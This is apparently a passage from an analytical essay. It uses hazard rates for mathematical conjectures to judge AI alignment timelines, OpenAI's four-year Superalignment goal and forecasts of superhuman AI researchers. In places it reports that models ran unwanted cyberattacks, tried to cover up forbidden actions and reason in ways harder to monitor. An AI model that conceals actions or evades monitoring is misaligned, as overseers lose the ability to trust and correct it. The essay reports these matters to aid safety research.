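| First Proof, third round, GPT-6 Astra alone | $36 | 7 | $5 |
| First Proof, third round, ProofCouncil | $1,888 | 9 | $210 |
| OpenAI's October release (rough estimate) | $0.4–4 million | 372 | $1,100–$11,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, original run at $300 per attempt | About $20,000 | 2 | About $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | Over $220,000 | 5 conjectures | Over $44,000 |

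Costs rise as the easier problems run out. At true prices, the original FrontierMath Erdős run cost about $37,000 and resolved three conjectures, including the one that went over budget. The remaining spending, $180,000 or more, resolved only two more, although some of it went on repeating earlier successes. In First Proof's third round, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone but cost 52 times as much.

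These prices also go out of date quickly. In First Proof's second round, OpenAI's model solved five problems for $117, or $23 each. About four months later, the model's successor solved seven for $36, or $5 each. The problems were different, so an easier set may explain part of the drop.

To turn a success rate per attempt into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how many attempts people will make each year. Ten attempts a year at 1% each give nearly a 10% chance of resolution within the year, while one attempt every ten years gives about a 0.1% chance in a given year. Nobody counted attempts for most of the past, and the future number depends on prices and on whether anyone thinks to try a particular problem.

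The chance that an attempt succeeds can also jump when a new model appears. Problem 548 had been open for 64 years (since 1962) and problem 1 for 95 (since 1931) when a few attempts with GPT-6 Astra, at hundreds of dollars each, resolved them. How long either conjecture would stay open had come to depend mainly on when a capable model would exist and who would run it. Nobody could have predicted the date of resolution from the conjecture's age or the success rate of earlier models.

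One model's failures are weak evidence about how the next model will do. In FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in two of its 68 attempts, while the other four models made 272 attempts between them without a success. Laplace's rule, applied to those 272 failures, would have given about a 4% chance of two or more successes in the next 68 attempts.

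## How far alignment questions resemble mathematical conjectures

The waiting times and success rates measured so far come from problems that someone had written down, usually precisely. Several researchers have nevertheless used mathematics as a guide to open problems in AI, though none gave the comparison much weight.

AI Impacts collected its conjectures partly to help date conceptual problems. Bergal suggested that the time taken to solve maths problems could inform a first estimate of how long open theoretical problems in AI will take, to the extent that the two kinds of problem are similar, but did not say how similar they are.

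A half-life of 117 years means that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year. In 2021, Davidson used this figure as one of four starting points for forecasting human-level AI.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
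| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson considered the data on conjectures better than the data for any other class, but doubted that resolving a conjecture is much like developing human-level AI. The final choice was 1/300, within a preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. (Epoch AI's summary gives this first-year chance as 4%, which is actually the resulting chance of human-level AI by 2036.)

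Using 1/170 instead would have raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 6.4%. The AI Impacts model implies 9% over the same 16 years because it keeps the yearly chance constant at 1/170, whereas Davidson's rule reduces it after each failure.

Neither Bergal nor Davidson applied the figure to alignment. The figure may suit alignment better than it suits building human-level AI, if alignment depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Whether it needs such an idea is one of the main disagreements in the field.

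### P versus NP as a level of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) proposed that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. Chris Olah, a researcher at the company, charted this idea with five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP stands for a problem that is extremely hard but perhaps not hopeless. The chart shows how different people might spread their probability across the levels, but it gives no dates.

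In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, used the chart to explain why current models' good behaviour was only limited reassurance. He thought alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme. He was "somewhat skeptical of a P vs. NP level of difficulty" but thought it could be close to that.

Calling alignment "as hard as P versus NP" could mean that it needs the same amount of work or the same kind of work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a forum post about Olah's chart, argues for the second reading. It estimates that P versus NP may need far less total work than the Apollo program did, but that few people are qualified to do it and a government could not speed it up much by hiring more of them.

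According to the post, putting alignment in the same class as P versus NP is much easier to justify if you believe that most current safety work will not help to control AI systems much smarter than people, and that controlling them requires some abstract advance that few researchers, if any, are pursuing. The author doubts both claims because safety in most fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, comes from adding precautions and fixing faults until the result is safe enough.

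Engineering can depend on a missing theory. The author points out that nobody could have made steam engines properly safe without most of thermodynamics. If alignment is similar, the record of conjectures may help estimate how long the missing theory will take, but not the engineering that follows.

### A fixed statement

The wording of a conjecture stays fixed while it is unresolved. In 2026, Alpöge's Lean code proved the same statement that Riemann published in 1859. Alignment questions leave much more unspecified, such as how reliable AI systems must be and what should happen when their designers and users want different things.

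Mathematics has vague problems too, such as two of Hilbert's 23 and half of those still open from the first Kourovka issue. Vague questions can become precise, as Varro's remark about honeycombs eventually did. But the studies of waiting times mostly omit such problems or start counting only once a problem has a clear statement. Their rates therefore exclude the time spent finding the right question, which may be most of the wait for a conceptual problem.

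Some alignment questions are already precise enough to avoid this objection, such as whether a given training method reduces how often a particular model lies on a particular test. But answering many such questions may not answer the broad question.

### An agreed test of success

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, and the proof assistant Lean can check one that no person could have written. Alignment may lack this advantage where it matters most, in overseeing very capable AI systems. Anthropic compares that task to judging chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't reliably do the reverse.

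Hubinger describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than you are, and makes the same point about it. People can find and fix a model's faults when they can read a record of what it did and tell whether that was acceptable. Once they can no longer tell, they have no reliable way to know whether a fix worked. In 2025, Hubinger thought models had not yet reached this stage.

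Researchers can create a test where none exists naturally, for example by training a model to have a hidden flaw and seeing whether a method finds or removes it. They know the right answer because they planted the flaw. It is uncertain whether a method that works on planted flaws also works on flaws that arise by themselves.

Experts also disagree about which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

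This disagreement is weaker evidence of a difference from mathematics than it seems, because the researchers were judging plans. Mathematicians might disagree just as much about which approach to P versus NP deserves a year's work. But they rarely disagree for long about whether a finished proof is correct, and many of alignment's central questions have no equivalent of such a proof.

### A target that moves

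A method that makes one AI system safe may fail on its successor, whereas a correct proof stays correct. In early 2024 Hubinger listed three ways training might produce dangerously misaligned models. One was pre-training alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered the estimated chance of a catastrophic problem arising this way from 5–10% to 1–5%, but was still most worried about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Developers had barely begun that kind of training.

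Hubinger also observed that misaligned models were easy to catch, partly because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. A year later, written reasoning was a less dependable way to catch them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

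The alignment problem can also become easier as AI systems change. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reports that its author grew less worried over about five years, mainly because language models turned out to have helpful properties and researchers made progress in aligning them. A mathematical conjecture gets easier only when people learn more, but developers can also make alignment easier by choosing which kind of AI system to build.

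Some theoretical alignment questions stay the same as AI systems change, because they concern any agent that reasons about itself or other agents. The record of how long conjectures take to be resolved is a better guide to these questions than to problems with a specific generation of models. But a solution may be of little practical use if developers build systems that the theory does not describe.

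### The amount of effort

The history of conjectures would be a fairer guide if alignment received a similar amount of work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the work put into each level of Olah's chart.

| Work | Period | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP so far | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
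| AI safety so far | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

These figures are very rough. The author got them from chatbots, whose estimates for AI safety differed severalfold depending on the model and the sources it used. The author takes about 10,000 person-years as a middle value.

On that basis, AI safety has received about 400 person-years of work per calendar year, compared with 55 to 110 for P versus NP. If the chance of a solution rose in proportion to effort, a problem with a 1% chance of being solved each year at the P versus NP level of effort would have about a 4–7% chance at the AI safety level. This estimate is probably too high, because AI safety covers many problems and most of the people working on it are not looking for one missing idea. The few problems that most resemble conjectures, such as those about how agents reason about themselves, have received only a small share of the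 work.

The comparison also does not account for the growth of AI safety research. Much of that work is recent, so the first ten or fifteen years without a solution are weaker evidence of difficulty than the same number of years on a famous conjecture.

### Alignment problems with a mathematical statement

A few alignment-related problems have a formal statement, or acquired one, so it is possible to date them as one would a conjecture.

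| Problem | Posed | Formal status | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain of truth | 1993 | Solved in 2016 | 23 years |
| Logical uncertainty | By 1964 in a broad form, 2016 as a precise criterion | Criterion met in 2016 | 52 years, or none |
| Löbian obstacle | 2013 | Partial answers, with no agreed end point | 13 years so far |
| Computational no-coincidence conjecture | 2025 | Not refuted, and no well-known proof | Nearly 2 years so far |

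Four well-known examples are too few to estimate a hazard rate, especially since two are well known partly because someone solved them. They are more useful for seeing how much a formal solution settles.

**The grain of truth problem** comes from game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's initial beliefs give some probability, the "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do. Their play then approaches an equilibrium in which nobody gains by changing strategy.

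The difficulty is finding a set of strategies that contains the players' best responses. A player who considers every strategy in the set may find that the best response is too complicated to be in it, so the other players would have given that response no probability. For example, the best response to a suitable mixture of all computable strategies may not be computable.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein found a suitable set of strategies in 2016. Their players can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering randomly in borderline cases. The set contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players are using.

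This settled the formal problem and showed that agents can model equally capable agents without contradiction. It did not show how to do so with limited computing power, because no ordinary computer can implement the oracle exactly. The problem also asked for a "reasonably large" set of strategies, so even here, deciding what counted as a solution took some judgement.

**Logical uncertainty** concerns what to believe about mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of their beliefs, so it would assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any claim about a distant digit of π, even if nobody had calculated that digit. Haim Gaifman had studied how to assign probabilities to logical sentences by 1964, but there was no agreed standard for how a reasoner with limited time should do it.

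In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a standard for judging the probabilities assigned to mathematical sentences. They treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays out if the sentence is true. The prices meet the standard if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The group also gave an algorithm that meets this standard, and called it logical induction.

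"Logical Induction" (2016) introduced both a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and an algorithm that meets it, so the precise problem had no waiting time. Counting from Gaifman's 1964 work on probabilities for logical sentences, the wait was 52 years. Both figures are correct, but the difference shows why conjectures are a poor guide to how long a problem will take when its main difficulty is finding the right definition.

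Logical induction was an advance on the informal question because it gave a definition from which many desirable properties follow. But its guarantees are mostly about the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use, so an AI system can't use it to decide what to believe about a hard claim by tomorrow.

**The Löbian obstacle**, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013, arises when an agent wants to build a successor it can trust. Suppose the agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and wants its successor to follow the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor in general, the agent must show that any action those axioms prove safe really is safe.

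A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. If a system of axioms of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. The agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation is weaker than the last.

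Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested partial ways around the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. Logical induction later provided another, because its reasoners come to trust their own future beliefs in a probabilistic sense. But these reasoners only form beliefs, while the agent in the original problem also had to choose actions and build successors. Since Löb's theorem is proven, researchers still need to find a different notion of trust that is strong enough to be useful, and they have not agreed on what would count as success.

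**The computational no-coincidence conjecture** is the alignment question most like an ordinary mathematical conjecture. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, posed it in February 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into another in a way that can be undone. Suppose such a circuit works on strings of 3n bits and never turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros.

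It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a random circuit had no input ending in n zeros whose output also ended in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the expected number of cases is about 2ⁿ. The chance of finding none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ when n = 10.

The conjecture is that when a circuit has a certain property that would be an unlikely coincidence in a random circuit, there is always a short explanation. More precisely, it is that some fast checking program accepts a short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. Alignment researchers would similarly like to explain why a neural network behaves in a surprisingly regular way, instead of relying on tests that cover only a few inputs.

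If P equalled NP, a fast program could check the property directly, and the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that P and NP differ. That question was still open in December 2026, so nobody had refuted the conjecture by then. A proof of the conjecture would not settle P versus NP, but none is among the year's well-known results.

Even a proof would leave much of the informal question open. It would show that explanations exist without showing how to find them, and it would apply to circuits with one specific property rather than to trained neural networks. A refutation would also be useful, since it would show that some regular behaviour may have no short explanation.

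In all four cases, getting from an informal worry to a safer AI system requires finding a good formal statement of the problem, resolving it, and applying the result to real systems. Waiting times for conjectures measure only the second of these steps.

### What AI can speed up

AI has made the middle step much faster. OpenAI could try about 4,000 math problems partly because mathematics has good ways to discard wrong answers. The same approach should work for alignment problems where someone has already identified a failure and found a way to measure it.

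AI systems seem much worse at judging which research to do. Baig and colleagues used the researchers' scores to select 92 pairs of AI-written proposals where the researchers had a clear and confident preference, and asked models to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

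Baig and colleagues calculated the 77% by drawing a separate researcher's score for each proposal and comparing the two, because some pairs had no other researcher who had scored both proposals. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The models' scores are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 probably does worse than the researchers but might not be much better than chance.

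Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which leaves only about four correct answers on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, which might be easier to correct than generally poor judgement.

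Models that do well at other tasks do not necessarily have this kind of judgement. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The same weakness appears outside safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human researchers went on to pursue in four areas of computing. The AI systems were better at finding the directions that people worked on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest marks to those whose ideas no human paper shared. This suggests that the AI proposals did not score badly just because they were original.

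Weak judgement matters more when ideas are easy to produce. Suppose one in 100 AI-written solutions to a conceptual problem is sound, and a reviewer classifies 77% of solutions correctly, whether sound or not. Out of 1,000 solutions, the reviewer would accept about eight sound ones and 228 unsound ones. At 60% accuracy, the reviewer would accept six sound ones and 396 unsound ones. These numbers are only an illustration, because choosing between two proposals is a different task. With a proof checker, nearly all accepted answers would be correct.

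Baig and colleagues built their test because automating safety research will require models to do well at tasks whose results are hard to verify. Hubinger supports handing as much alignment research as possible to AI, but expects people to remain heavily involved in the hard parts. An AI that does this research must also be trustworthy, and ensuring that may require solving some of the same problems first.

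### A goal revised instead of reached

Researchers in a field without fixed statements can also change their goals. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. Lindsey describes its original long-term aim as "fully understanding the mechanisms" of these models by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026 the team announced that it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

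The complete account had proved difficult, while turning a model's internal activity into readable text was going better. The team already uses tools that do this to monitor models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the old goal. Models had carried out unwanted cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

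Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and using experiments to measure progress.

These changes of goal may have been wise, but they are hard to record as waiting times because nobody reached the original goal or showed that it was impossible. One could treat each abandoned goal as a censored observation, but researchers are more likely to drop a goal that is proving hard, and the Kaplan–Meier method does not allow for that.

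Counting a revised goal as a success would be worse. Suppose a field sets ten goals. Ten years later it has reached two, replaced four with easier ones that it then reached, and made no breakthrough on the other four. If only the original goals count, two out of ten is consistent with a half-life of 31 years. If the replacements also count, six out of ten gives a half-life of less than eight years.

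## What the waiting times imply for setting a date

In July 2023 OpenAI set a deadline for solving a large part of the alignment problem. The history of conjectures can help us judge how realistic that deadline was and what kind of date would have been better.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people. The company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on the problem. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, then run it on a huge scale.

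OpenAI gave three reasons for optimism: some ideas had shown promise in early experiments, ways of measuring progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. According to a footnote, a solution would also have to convince machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

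Leike told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the team chose four years because AI might improve quickly and the team wanted a solution before anyone needed it. The deadline was ambitious, though the team thought it could meet it, and was not an estimate of how hard the problem was. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he worked backwards from 2027. The team should know which techniques to use by mid-2025 and have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026, provided AI was capable enough by then.

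The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Quartz reported that other research groups at the company would take over the work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never got anything close to the promised computing power. One added that nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20%. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August.

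The deadline has not passed, but OpenAI is behind Leike's schedule. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the alignment deadline. It also acknowledged that it did not yet know how to let AI fully take over building its successors while keeping them aligned.

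### The rate the goal needed

If aligning superintelligence were a single problem with a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of solving it in four years would be 1 − e^(−0.04), or 4%. An even chance would require a rate of 0.693/4, or 17% a year, and a 90% chance would require 58%. At a rate of 58%, the chance of a solution in any one year is 44%, because the rate applies only while the problem is still open. The table compares these rates with those measured for conjectures.

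| Hazard rate per year | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a solution in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Famous conjectures, AI Impacts | 2% |
| 1% | Famous conjectures, Hisano and Sornette | 4% |
| 2.4% | First issue of the Kourovka Notebook | 9% |
| 10.8% | Thurston's questions, 2002–2013 | 35% |
| 17% | Needed for an even chance | 50% |
| 18% | Millennium problems since the start of 2025 | 51% |
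| 58% | Needed for a 90% chance | 90% |

An even chance of a solution therefore required a rate that well-known problems have reached only in exceptional periods. The surge in answers to Thurston's questions came after twenty years of preparation, and the recent rate for the Millennium problems is based on only two results. Those problems also had precise statements from the start.

Under Leike's schedule, most of the chance of success fell in the last year. If the rate had stayed at 1% for the three years it took to build the automated researcher, an even chance of success by the deadline would have required a rate of about 66% in the fourth. The plan depended on that researcher, and the record of human mathematicians is weak evidence about whether such a plan would work.

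In June 2026, with a year to go, 218 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* put the chance at 1%. This happens to match the 1% rate, but the forecast is about an announcement, which OpenAI could make without a solution or not make even if one were found.

### Several problems at once

OpenAI's plan needed a training method, a way to check the resulting model and stress tests of the whole process. If a goal requires solving five independent problems within four years, and each has an even chance of being solved by then, the chance of solving all five is 0.5⁵, or 3%. For a 50% chance of solving all five, each problem needs an 87% chance, or a hazard rate of 51% a year. If the hazard rate for each problem is 1% a year, the chance of solving all five is about 1 in 11 million.

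Solving all five problems is more likely if their outcomes are correlated. Suppose the field is equally likely to be on a good track, where each problem has an 80% chance of being solved, or a bad one, where each has a 20% chance. Each problem still has an even chance overall, but the chance of solving all five rises from 3% to 16%. If a single idea would solve all of them, the chance rises to 50%. That is the maximum, because solving all five can't be more likely than solving any particular one.

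If any one of several approaches would be enough, the chance of success is lower when their failures are correlated. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed the head of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Suppose three approaches each have a 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 78% if they are independent, but only 40% if they would all fail for the same reason.

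### Older problems and faster research

By 2023, researchers had been working on AI safety for about twenty years and on some formal problems, such as the Löbian obstacle, for ten. If the hazard rate falls over time, each year without a solution lowers the chance of finding one the next year, so a forecast has to take those years into account.

AI may also have raised the rate. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The estimate is based on a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of that speed-up, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about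 1.7.

The next table shows the chance of solving one problem within four years. The last two columns assume that each of those years is equivalent to 1.7 and ten years of earlier work, respectively.

| Model | Open for 10 years | Open for 20 years | 20 years, research 1.7 times as fast | 20 years, research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 1% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 33% |
| Davidson, N = 100, v = 1 | 4% | 3% | 5% | 25% |
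| Half easy (rate 0.1), half hard (rate 0.001) | 9% | 4% | 7% | 15% |
| Gott's rule | 29% | 17% | 25% | 67% |

A falling hazard rate does not always give a lower forecast than a constant one. Gott's rule gives the highest figures, but it is least reliable for young problems. I would put more weight on the other three rows.

The speed-up of 1.7 is uncertain. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR's 95% interval for the overall speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests widen the range to 1.1–2.9. METR also removed some key evidence from the public version. Most of the tests had clear goals and checkable results, so the speed-up is probably smaller for conceptual work.

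Based on OpenAI's figures, the speed-up could be larger. According to Kahn, the company's research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday in August 2026. If an agent did as much work in a day as a person, the total effort would be 4.1 times the human effort, and an annual rate of 1% would become 4.1%, which gives a 15% chance over four years. But agents do much of the routine work, and the figure covers all research at the company.

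For a single problem, the forecast depends most on how much research speeds up. Research that is ten times as fast raises the forecast by a factor of between three and a half and eight and a half. The choice of model changes it by a factor of about five, and whether the problem has been open for ten years or twenty changes it by a factor of about two at most. For several problems, whether we assume they are independent matters far more. If each of five problems has a 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance of solving all five in four years is 4% when one idea solves them all, and about 400,000 times smaller when they are independent. Research ten times as fast would raise the chance for independent problems to only 0.4%.

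### How little time there may be

The AI Futures Project expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for a pause or a much slower pace.

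There are 13 months from 5 December 2026 to the end of 2027. At the historical rate of 1% a year, a famous conjecture has a half-life of 69 years, so the time left may be less than 2% of that. For an even chance of solving one problem, the years available multiplied by the speed-up over the 1% rate must reach about 69.

| Time available | Speed-up needed for an even chance |
|---|---|
| Until the end of 2027 | 65 times |
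| Four years | 17 times |
| Ten years | 7 times |
| 41 years | 1.7 times |

Slowing AI development can therefore raise the odds of solving alignment in time as much as speeding up alignment research does. Doubling the time available has the same effect as doubling the rate of research progress, as long as research continues during the slowdown.

A superhuman AI researcher could also raise the rate when little time is left. Christiano told Patel that the hope is for AI systems to work out how to control superintelligence during the period of very rapid progress. The history of conjectures does not rule out a 65-fold speed-up, but people would have to trust and check the work of a system they did not yet know how to align.

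The forecast could easily be wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their earlier scenario predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers both forecasters who shortened their estimates after METR's study and many who remained sceptical. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. That leaves three or four years, so an even chance would still require a speed-up of about 17 to 23 times.

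### Is it worth setting a date at all?

The best argument for a deadline is that it can change how much work people do. Historical rates come from problems that mathematicians mostly worked on when they chose to. A deadline gives a company a reason to assign staff and computing power to a problem now. Leike wanted the deadline to create urgency, and accepted that the team would have to tell the public if they missed it. OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 shows that a dated goal can be met, though the company judged its own success and the goal was a defined capability rather than an open conceptual problem.

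AI has also made the old rates less relevant. A forecaster who applied the 1% rate to the Millennium problems at the start of 2025 would have expected about 0.1 resolutions by December 2026, and there were two. If AI speeds up alignment research similarly, a four-year goal is less far-fetched than the history of human work suggests.

But the Superalignment team had a deadline and still did not get the resources. The team based its deadline on when people might need a solution, which has no bearing on when someone will find one. Others may also make plans that depend on a promised solution, and a team under pressure to deliver may settle for an easier version of the problem.

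Because the team ended early, its failure is also very little evidence about whether the plan could have worked. Even at the 17% rate needed for an even chance over four years, ten months of work would have had only a 13% chance of success. The failure is evidence about OpenAI's commitment to the plan.

I think the case for deadlines holds for the work that leads up to a solution, such as running an experiment or building a test, but is much weaker for the solution itself.

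### What kind of date to set

Waiting times give the least support to a date set as a promise of a solution. Being 90% confident of a solution within four years requires a rate of 58% a year, and no long-run rate for famous conjectures comes close to that. Someone who already had most of the solution could still make such a promise, but the support would come from that knowledge and not from the historical record.

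The evidence supports giving a probability of a solution by a certain date better than it supports predicting a single date. For one precisely stated problem open for ten or twenty years, I would give a 2–10% chance of a solution within four years at the pace of research before AI, and more if evidence shows that AI has sped up that kind of work. The forecast should state how many problems have to be solved, how they depend on each other and who decides whether a solution counts.

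Such probabilities can change quickly. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. Kokotajlo's version of the group's model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The group later estimated a speedup of that size for that month. Anyone planning around such a forecast needs to be able to change the plan within months.

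A review date commits people to checking progress and possibly changing course. Suppose a team thinks its problem is equally likely to be tractable, with a hazard rate of 58% a year, or hard, with a rate of 1%. At the start, the team has a 47% chance of meeting a four-year deadline. If the problem is still unsolved after two years, the chance that it is tractable falls to 24%, and the chance of meeting the deadline falls to 18%. The team could decide in advance to move half its staff to another approach if it has no solution by the two-year review.

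Waiting times support this use of a date, but only for testing optimistic beliefs. If the two possible rates were 1% and 2%, two years without a solution would barely change the odds between them. The team would learn more from intermediate results, so Leike's milestones for 2025 and 2026 were useful, but they lacked a rule for what to do if the team missed one. When asked what would happen if the team failed, Leike mentioned finding more time or changing the approach, depending on the state of the world.

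The remaining option is to set a condition that developers must meet before they take the next step, such as training or releasing a more capable model. Nobody has to predict when a solution will arrive, so this option suits a problem that could take two years or two hundred to solve. OpenAI has already acted on safety concerns in this way. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in August that the company was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns.

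OpenAI's leaders have since argued for conditions that apply more widely. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary of the same title, Pachocki's position is that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary, but that it can't manage the risk alone and that companies need enforceable safety standards. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared standards.

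The waiting times also show how long a condition could delay developers. If they had to wait for a conceptual breakthrough with a 1% chance of arriving each year, they would have an even chance of waiting more than 69 years. Few companies would keep to such a condition while competitors moved ahead. Leike described to AXRP how a company might come to abandon a condition. In his example, the company holds back a model that could earn a billion dollars a week, experts remain worried but their tests are inconclusive, and the pressure to release the model grows with each week of delay.

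Leike's answer was to get much better at measuring how aligned a model is. A condition based on measurements, such as how often a model deceives its users or whether monitors catch planted misbehaviour, is easier to enforce than one that requires researchers to have solved alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such checks, including alignment tests and close monitoring when the company uses a model internally. Passing them does not show that the underlying problem is solved, and a more capable model may need different tests.

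Someone other than the developer should also judge whether a model has passed. Leike made this point in 2023, noting that the Superalignment team was badly placed to audit OpenAI because it was part of the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that began evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in November 2026. Their findings could serve as a condition only if OpenAI agreed beforehand which results would stop it from going ahead.
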